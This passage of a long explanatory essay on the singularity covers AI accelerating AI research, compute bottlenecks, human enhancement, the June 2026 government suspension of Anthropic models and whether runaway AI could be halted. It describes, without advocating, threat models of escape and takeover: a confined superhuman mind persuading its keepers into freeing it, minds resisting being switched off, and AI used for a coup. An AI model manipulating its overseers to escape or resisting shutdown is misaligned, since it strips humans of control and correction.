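| TasteVal, computing needed | doubled every 14 months | doubled every 3 months | 4.7 |
| TasteVal, final results | doubled every 14.6 months | the same | 1 |
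| OpenAI's loss | fell 0.022 a year | fell 0.156 a year | 7.1 |

The analyses use different units, so their ratios do not contradict one another. But each finds at most one change of pace. A loop above the threshold would make the pace keep rising, because each gain would bring the next one sooner. If AI tools gave researchers a single lasting boost, the data would show one bend and then a new steady rate, which is the pattern these analyses fit.

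Forethought's researchers have tried to estimate the returns exponent's more measurable relative, the ratio r, which has to stay above 1 for AI software to speed up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If automated researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

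| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long |

If r is 1.2, ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient, and doublings then take about a third as long as they did at first. Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

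Estimates of r rely on data from years in which researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. If the extra experiments produced much of the progress, the estimates overstate labour's contribution. In Cotra's square-root formula, doubling the labour with a fixed stock of chips raises research output by only 41%, so r would have to be above 2, not 1, for growth to accelerate.

The limit is much harder if labour and experiments are poor substitutes. Suppose that research output is

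2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/computing power),

with both starting at 1. An infinite number of researchers would then only double the output. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested the question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could replace computing power. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, it could not. Ten years of data from four companies were evidently too few to decide between them.

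In 2026, METR found that progress sped up although growth in computing power did not, so a shortage of chips had not prevented the first doubling. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing at its usual pace, so these findings do not show what AI could do with a fixed supply of computing power.

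TasteVal gives some reason to think that AI can loosen the limit that computing power places on research, because halving the number of experiments a researcher needs helps as much as doubling their computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would sustain an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that results on small, quickly scored tasks carry over to frontier research, and that the three-month doubling continues.

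Ege Erdil has long argued that a shortage of computing power will hold back automated research. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. For a sceptic, 20% is a high probability for an event within about two years. Erdil's position is compatible with METR's findings, since AI could double the pace of research once and then run short of chips or of tasks it can do alone.

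Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can verify and on open-ended tasks. They also think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects society.

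The claim about society matters little to the feedback loop, because the loop can run inside a few companies that adopt new tools immediately. The chasm matters more, because nearly all the evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear scores. The models tested in TasteVal did about half as well when they had to work out for themselves what counted as success. If progress in AI depends mainly on verifiable steps, such as faster code and lower loss, the loop could advance AI a long way despite the chasm. It would stall if progress came to depend on choosing new directions and AI remained poor at choosing them.

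### Has the singularity begun?

Several leaders of AI companies say that the singularity has begun or soon will. Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the help AI gave AI researchers a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 he said the world was now in the singularity. Also in 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it had begun, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it was near.

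Altman's smooth exponential curve, like Kurzweil's, has no special point, so nobody can be proved wrong about when the singularity starts. That makes the claim easy to accept, but it means little more than that AI is progressing very fast.

Vinge's definition also requires greater-than-human intelligence to exist and drive further gains. Some of this has happened. AI systems prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, choose small experiments more efficiently than experts, and probably account for most of the recent acceleration at one leading company. However, Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". People still decide what to build and do the work that AI cannot, and AI research would probably slow sharply without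 them.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard that is easier to check, which is when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The forecasters calculate from METR's figures that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and all of them now expect this point to arrive in 2027. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Since a single report with most of its evidence redacted changed the forecast this much, another report could reverse the change.

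By the end of 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, but nobody had shown that the acceleration was self-sustaining. A second large rise in the pace of research would be much stronger evidence that it is, provided that neither faster growth in computing power nor a backlog of human ideas explained the rise. Vinge allowed that a soft takeoff might have no clear beginning, and if that second rise comes, historians may well date the start of the singularity to 2026. On the evidence so far, Altman and Clark are declaring the singularity prematurely.

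## What the choice of technology changes, and whether the process could be stopped

If AI stays as far ahead of the other routes as it was in 2026, the first minds greater than human ones will probably be programs rather than people with better brains. If Vinge was right that the technology makes little difference, this will hardly affect what comes afterwards. There is a good argument for his view, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he needs.

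### Why the routes might converge

Whichever technology came first, the intelligences that followed might all end up running on much the same material, because the laws of physics are the same for all of them. Enhanced humans would be better scientists than anyone before them, and they would know that neurons are slow and that children take decades to grow up. If they wanted still more intelligence, they would build AI or hand over parts of their own thinking to machines. Emulated people could do the same, and an AI running on silicon might find something better. Similarly, early factories ran on water wheels or steam engines, but nearly all of them later switched to electricity, whichever they had started with.

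Competition adds to the pressure. If one group kept to neurons out of loyalty to the human body, another could overtake it by switching.

The argument assumes that the first minds can switch technologies and want to. If embryo selection added seven IQ points and then stalled, people would keep trying to build AI at about the usual pace. If repeated selection produced much cleverer people, they might understand AI well enough to refuse to build it.

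Even if every route led to the same material, the resulting minds might still want different things, because two programs running on identical chips can have opposite goals.

### What the first minds could settle

A mind that has goals has a reason to give its successors the same goals, because a successor with different ones might work against it. Human parents have little control over their children's goals, but a program that copies itself or designs its own replacement may have a great deal. The first minds' values could then survive every later change of material. Chalmers concluded that people must build the right values into the first AIs, according to *Intelligence explosion*, a page on the AI safety site Alignment Forum. His advice makes sense only if the outcome depends on the starting point.

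Values might also change along the way. In 2010 Vinge asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and thought this might be the most important question for anyone hoping for a good long-term outcome. If many minds compete for chips and energy, the ones that put the most effort into growing will end up with most of both, whatever their makers cared about. Values would then converge too, though probably not on anything people would choose.

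The first mind's values are more likely to last if it gets far enough ahead to end the competition. How far ahead it gets depends on the pace of growth. If capability doubles every two years, a leader with a six-month head start is about 19% ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, the same head start makes it 64 times as capable as that rival. A slow route therefore leaves more room for rivals with other values, and for people to correct mistakes.

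Vinge worried that the "first-movers" might block other kinds of mind, but he counted humans and their near-term enhancements among those first-movers. He thought that, despite their biological limits, people could keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them.

### Would enhanced humans be safer?

In 1993 Vinge hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer than AI, since it lets people take part in the change, but he ended up sure only that it might give them more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than one "based on fang and talon".

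Vinge's friend Mike Gannis made the same objection, in a remark that Vinge paraphrased in 2005. Gannis said that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", which machines designed from scratch could do without. If people were going to turn themselves into gods, he said, the only person he would trust to go first was himself.

Gannis was right that human ancestry does not guarantee safety, but he did not show that machines would be safer. Evolution also gave people sympathy and a sense of fairness, and societies have long experience of restraining ambitious individuals. A designed mind lacks human aggression only if its designers know how to leave it out. Developers train today's AI on human writing, which contains plenty of aggression. They then reward it for succeeding at tasks, which can encourage a different kind of ruthlessness.

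The worry about an elite would apply even if the enhanced people were no more aggressive than anyone else. A small group with a large advantage could dominate the rest while believing it was helping them. Vinge's answer was to spread the benefits as widely as possible. He thought nobody could ban secret military research on IA, so governments should encourage public research. He also argued that humanity as a whole is already a source of greater-than-human wisdom, which technology could draw on gradually.

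Vinge still found intelligence amplification attractive in 2005 because it might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached. He didn't expect it to slow the transition, but he thought it might allow some thoughtful control. The history of chess makes this hope look weaker, since people who overrule the best programs now mostly make worse moves. To keep control of AI, enhanced people would have to improve about as fast as AI does, or at least remain good at judging its work.

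### Halting AI and enhancing humans first

Some people would avoid this race by stopping AI. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under the conditions of the time, and he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why would making humans smarter help*, on the book's website, explains what they would do with the time a halt provided.

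Yudkowsky and Soares want people to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI that reliably wants what its makers intend. They think the problem is solvable but too hard for today's researchers, who cannot tell a real solution from one that only sounds good. Alchemists made the same mistake when they thought they knew how to make gold. In most sciences people can learn from such mistakes, but a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or von Neumann would know when they were fooling themselves.

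Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could not safely do this work instead. An AI clever enough to solve the problem would also be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", because the cleverest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced people might try to seize power, but they think a well-designed institution could manage this risk if its members were visibly altruistic from the start and gained intelligence slowly.

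tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives further arguments for enhancement. (The author works on the subject, and "HIA" is human intelligence amplification.) One is a version of Bostrom's reversal test. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were exactly right, so making them more intelligent would probably reduce it. The first step is doubtful in the case of AI. If people were less intelligent, they might never manage to build a dangerous AI at all.

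tsvibt's argument about trial and error is better. Someone who does not mind a bad outcome can keep trying to build powerful AI and learn from each failure. Someone who wants a safe superintelligence may have to get it right the first time, which takes far more understanding. Extra intelligence should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones.

One objection is that some of the extra geniuses would work on AI and bring the danger closer. tsvibt replies that cleverer researchers would be more likely to see the danger, and that others would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously more able. Recent history gives this reply little support. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but all three companies went on building more powerful AI. People who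 understand a danger may still contribute to it if they expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* doubts that someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. These numbers have no clear meaning, but the gap could certainly be that large. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that their researchers are supposed to design a trustworthy AI, so nobody would have to control a hostile one. The same contributor adds that any silicon good enough to enhance a brain might be turned into a superintelligence without the brain, and prefers brain emulation. Emulation would keep human motives and add speed, but it is far behind AI and would need better AI to catch up.

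Others object to the plan on moral grounds, as in Truthdig's opinion piece *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Parents choosing an embryo is different from governments sterilising people by force. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", and children born for that purpose would have a job planned for them that they never chose.

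The plan's biggest problem is how long it would take. Even if scientists solved the remaining problems of repeated embryo selection tomorrow, the children would not start work as researchers until the late 2050s. Yudkowsky and Soares think these researchers might then need years or decades to finish. They also say that the plan cannot work alongside an AI race, and that the AI companies must be closed first. *A path to human autonomy*, an essay that also takes the dangers seriously, predicts that any delay will last at most a few years. If that is right, enhancement through embryos will come too late. A treatment that made adults much more intelligent would shorten the wait, but none exists yet.

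### Who controls the feedback loop

The choice of route also affects who gains power, and so does the way a single route develops. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. They expect AI to take over software research first, because it needs no physical work and AI companies already have the data. They expect chip production to come last, because it involves everything from mining to running factories.

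An intelligence explosion might need only the software loop, or it might need two or all three:

| What drives the explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Who would have power | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Months, to train a new model | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, probably in the US | about 50% |
| Software and chip design | Many months, to make enough new chips | Also chip firms and suppliers, in places such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands | about 75% |
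| Software, chip design and chip production | Years, to build factories | Also much of heavy industry, including in China and the Gulf states | about 90% |

The percentages are rough guesses, and they leave out regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues worry most about an explosion in software alone. A company with a slight lead could pull far ahead without needing anyone's factories, and its leaders might then use AI to carry out a coup. If progress required new factories, the company would depend on suppliers in many countries, which could bargain with it or refuse to cooperate. That would spread power more widely, though not necessarily to better governments. Authoritarian states might have an advantage because they can build quickly and make their citizens save more.

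The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic fits the expected order, since it came mainly from AI helping with research on AI models. But algorithms are easier to copy than factories. An employee who changes jobs can take an idea with them, and a rival may need only a hint to rediscover it. A lead in software could therefore be large but short-lived.

All three kinds of explosion could use the same silicon chips, so the material alone does not determine who ends up in charge. That depends more on which scarce resource the loop needs and who owns it. Embryo selection would need fertility clinics and parents who could afford them. Because most countries have such clinics, this route would be harder to monopolise than a large stock of chips, although rich families would benefit first.

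### Soft and hard takeoffs

In 2005 Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one. He imagined a hard takeoff starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or at the climax of an arms race. In 1998 he had described such a race, in which two states spy on each other's superintelligence projects, each convinced that whoever finishes first will win for good, until both take enormous risks in the final hours. He thought this might cause extinction.

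Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff lasting hours or days very unlikely, because training a leading AI model takes about three months, computing power is limited, and even a takeoff forecast with very aggressive assumptions gives a transition of several months. They add that by 2025 the best language models had arguably reached the human level earlier writers had in mind, and no sudden jump to superintelligence had followed.

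Progress might become much faster later. Davidson and colleagues measure it in effective compute, computing power adjusted for improvements in software. In 2025 this was doubling about every three months. They think it could conceivably double every day or so, since developers can make some improvements to a finished model within a day. Robots might also learn to build chips very quickly. They cite fruit flies, which have small brains and can double their numbers in about a day, as evidence that fast copying is possible.

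They also describe a less steady path, in which software improves about a thousandfold in a short time. Progress then slows until new chips and factories arrive, when it could speed up again. People would have the most time to act near the beginning, when they would also have the least evidence that anything unusual was happening.

Biological enhancement could hardly produce a hard takeoff by itself, because people would have a generation to respond to each gain. The danger would come when the enhanced people turned to a faster method.

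### Can a runaway process be stopped?

A process that sustains itself may still be reversible. Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, and his team stopped it the same afternoon by dropping in a rod that absorbed neutrons. A process can also be irreversible without sustaining itself. Hunters killed the last great auks in the 1840s, and no later decision could undo the extinction.

Above the threshold, each gain in intelligence brings the next one sooner, but people can still stop the growth as long as they control something it needs, such as chips or electricity, and can agree to act in time. They lose this ability if the minds or their owners become strong enough to resist, if copies spread too widely to be recalled, or if society comes to depend on the new minds so heavily that switching them off would be a disaster. Any of these could happen before growth becomes self-sustaining,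 or years after.

The pace matters because governments need time to decide. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If effective compute doubles every three months, a government that takes 19 days to respond still faces roughly the same AI, because compute has grown by about 16%. If compute doubles every day, it grows about 500,000-fold in that time.

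In 1993 Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined for long. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the masters would be 114 years for the prisoner, who over the years could surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He also thought that building strict rules into the mind would fail, because the rules would make it less capable and competition would favour a version without them.

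The prison argument assumes that the masters have already built such a mind and want its advice. Developers could avoid this problem by not building one, or by stopping at a less capable machine. Vinge's objection to rules is harder to avoid, because it applies to any machine whose makers have rivals. He used the same reasoning against laws that forbid AI.

### Does competition defeat every ban?

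Vinge wrote that all advances in automation bring such compelling economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the threat.

The ban on gene-edited babies seems to be a counterexample. He Jiankui produced the first ones in 2018, but a Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice and he served three years in prison, as Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* recounts. Nobody else is known to have done it since. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites an earlier survey of 39 countries, in which 25 banned such editing by law and four by guidelines. The rules were ambiguous in nine others and restrictive in one.

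Scientists themselves did much of the work of restraining heritable genome editing. The organisers of the 2018 summit at which He Jiankui appeared opposed trials for the time being, but thought it was time to define a responsible path towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Several leading gene-editing researchers then called for a moratorium. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other bodies called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium (ISCT, 2025). They repeated the call that November, after reports that companies were trying to make the practice seem normal (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

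Companies are still pursuing embryo editing. Undark (2026) named three American startups with this aim, one of which, Manhattan Genomics, had closed in March. By September its co-founder Cathy Tie was running another company, Origin Genomics, which was testing its method on cells in New York. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that the company hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, reply that there is little medical need for embryo editing, that nobody has shown it to be safe, and that the ethical questions remain open. *Navigating the human gene editing scene* describes international oversight as fragmented and largely voluntary, and notes that the World Health Organization planned to review its 2021 framework after three years but had published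 no assessment by the end of 2025.

This ban has held for reasons that do not apply to AI. Most parents who carry a serious genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by choosing among their embryos. A country that edited embryos for intelligence would wait decades for any advantage, and might harm the children. Vinge's argument is about technologies that offer a compelling advantage, so a ban on one that offers hardly any is a poor test of it. The ban also covers only editing, and companies in the United States are free to sell embryo selection for intelligence.

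Weapons are a better test of whether competition defeats attempts at restraint, and the results are mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest programme in history to make them, as Vinge would have predicted. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them and the military advantage is obvious.

### The Anthropic order of June 2026

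A more direct test came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, so Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but it had seen the method find only a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases but said this order was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts.

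The ban did not last. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commerce Department spokesman as saying that officials had worked to ensure "America remains the global leader in AI". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

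Vinge could point to the spokesman's remark as evidence that competition ended the ban. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned at the time that such limits could slow American companies and hand a victory to their Chinese rivals. But the government also made a lasting gain, because Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its leading models for testing before release, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. By August the Center for American Progress was calling the new arrangements "voluntary" in name only, in *The Trump Administration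 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

The episode shows that a government can have a leading AI switched off within hours if one company runs it on servers and obeys the law. It provides much less evidence about whether a government could stop the feedback loop. The order covered access to two finished models and did not require Anthropic to delete them or stop developing new ones. It did not prevent the doubled pace of progress that METR found at the company in October. The order also lasted only nineteen days, which is too short for a rival to overtake Anthropic, so it hardly tested whether a long ban could survive competition.

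### Models that nobody can recall

An order of this kind would not work on a model whose weights (its parameters) are public, because no government can collect every copy once thousands of people have one. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put it on a file-sharing network. Many developers now publish their models' weights deliberately. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about running one such model, the Chinese Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, less than many video games.

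A published model cannot be recalled, but publication alone does not keep intelligence growing, because downloaded copies do not become more capable. Training a much better successor still requires large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A government may therefore still be able to stop anyone from training one.

This control weakens as software improves. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 100 after ten doublings of software efficiency, and a small company could buy and hide that many. A halt that covered large training runs but allowed research on better methods would become harder to enforce each year, and the first model trained after the halt failed might be far more capable than its predecessors.

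### Where each route could be halted

The routes differ a good deal in how easily people could interrupt them, and in what would remain if they did:

| Route | Where people could stop it | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection and editing | Clinics, before a pregnancy | The births of enhanced people, and edits that they pass on |
| Brain implants | Device approval and surgery, or the computer outside the skull | Changes in brains that have adapted to the implant |
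| Networks of people and machines | No single place | Habits and institutions that rely on the network |
| AI | Chip factories, large training runs and companies' servers | Published weights and methods |
| Brain emulation | Brain scanning, then servers | Scans that someone has already copied |

Biological enhancement gives the most warning. Officials can inspect clinics, and a government that regretted allowing an enhancement would have about 25 years before the first enhanced children began to affect research. But a ban could only prevent further enhanced births. The people already enhanced would have the same rights as anyone else, and they might vote against the ban.

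Networks are probably the hardest to stop, because they have no clear beginning. Nobody would have had a reason to ban email in 1993, and by the time a network of people and machines behaved like a superhuman mind, hospitals and power stations might depend on it. Emulation would start in a specialised laboratory that is easy to find, but a finished scan is as easy to copy as any other file. If emulations are conscious, switching one off for good might also amount to killing someone.

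AI is easiest to halt before training, while it still depends on large, visible collections of chips. After training, a government can still act if the model stays on its developer's servers, as the American government did in June 2026. Once copies are public, a government can only slow the development of their successors, and it needs other countries to do the same. The point after which AI can no longer be stopped may therefore depend less on how intelligent the system is than on when somebody publishes or steals it.
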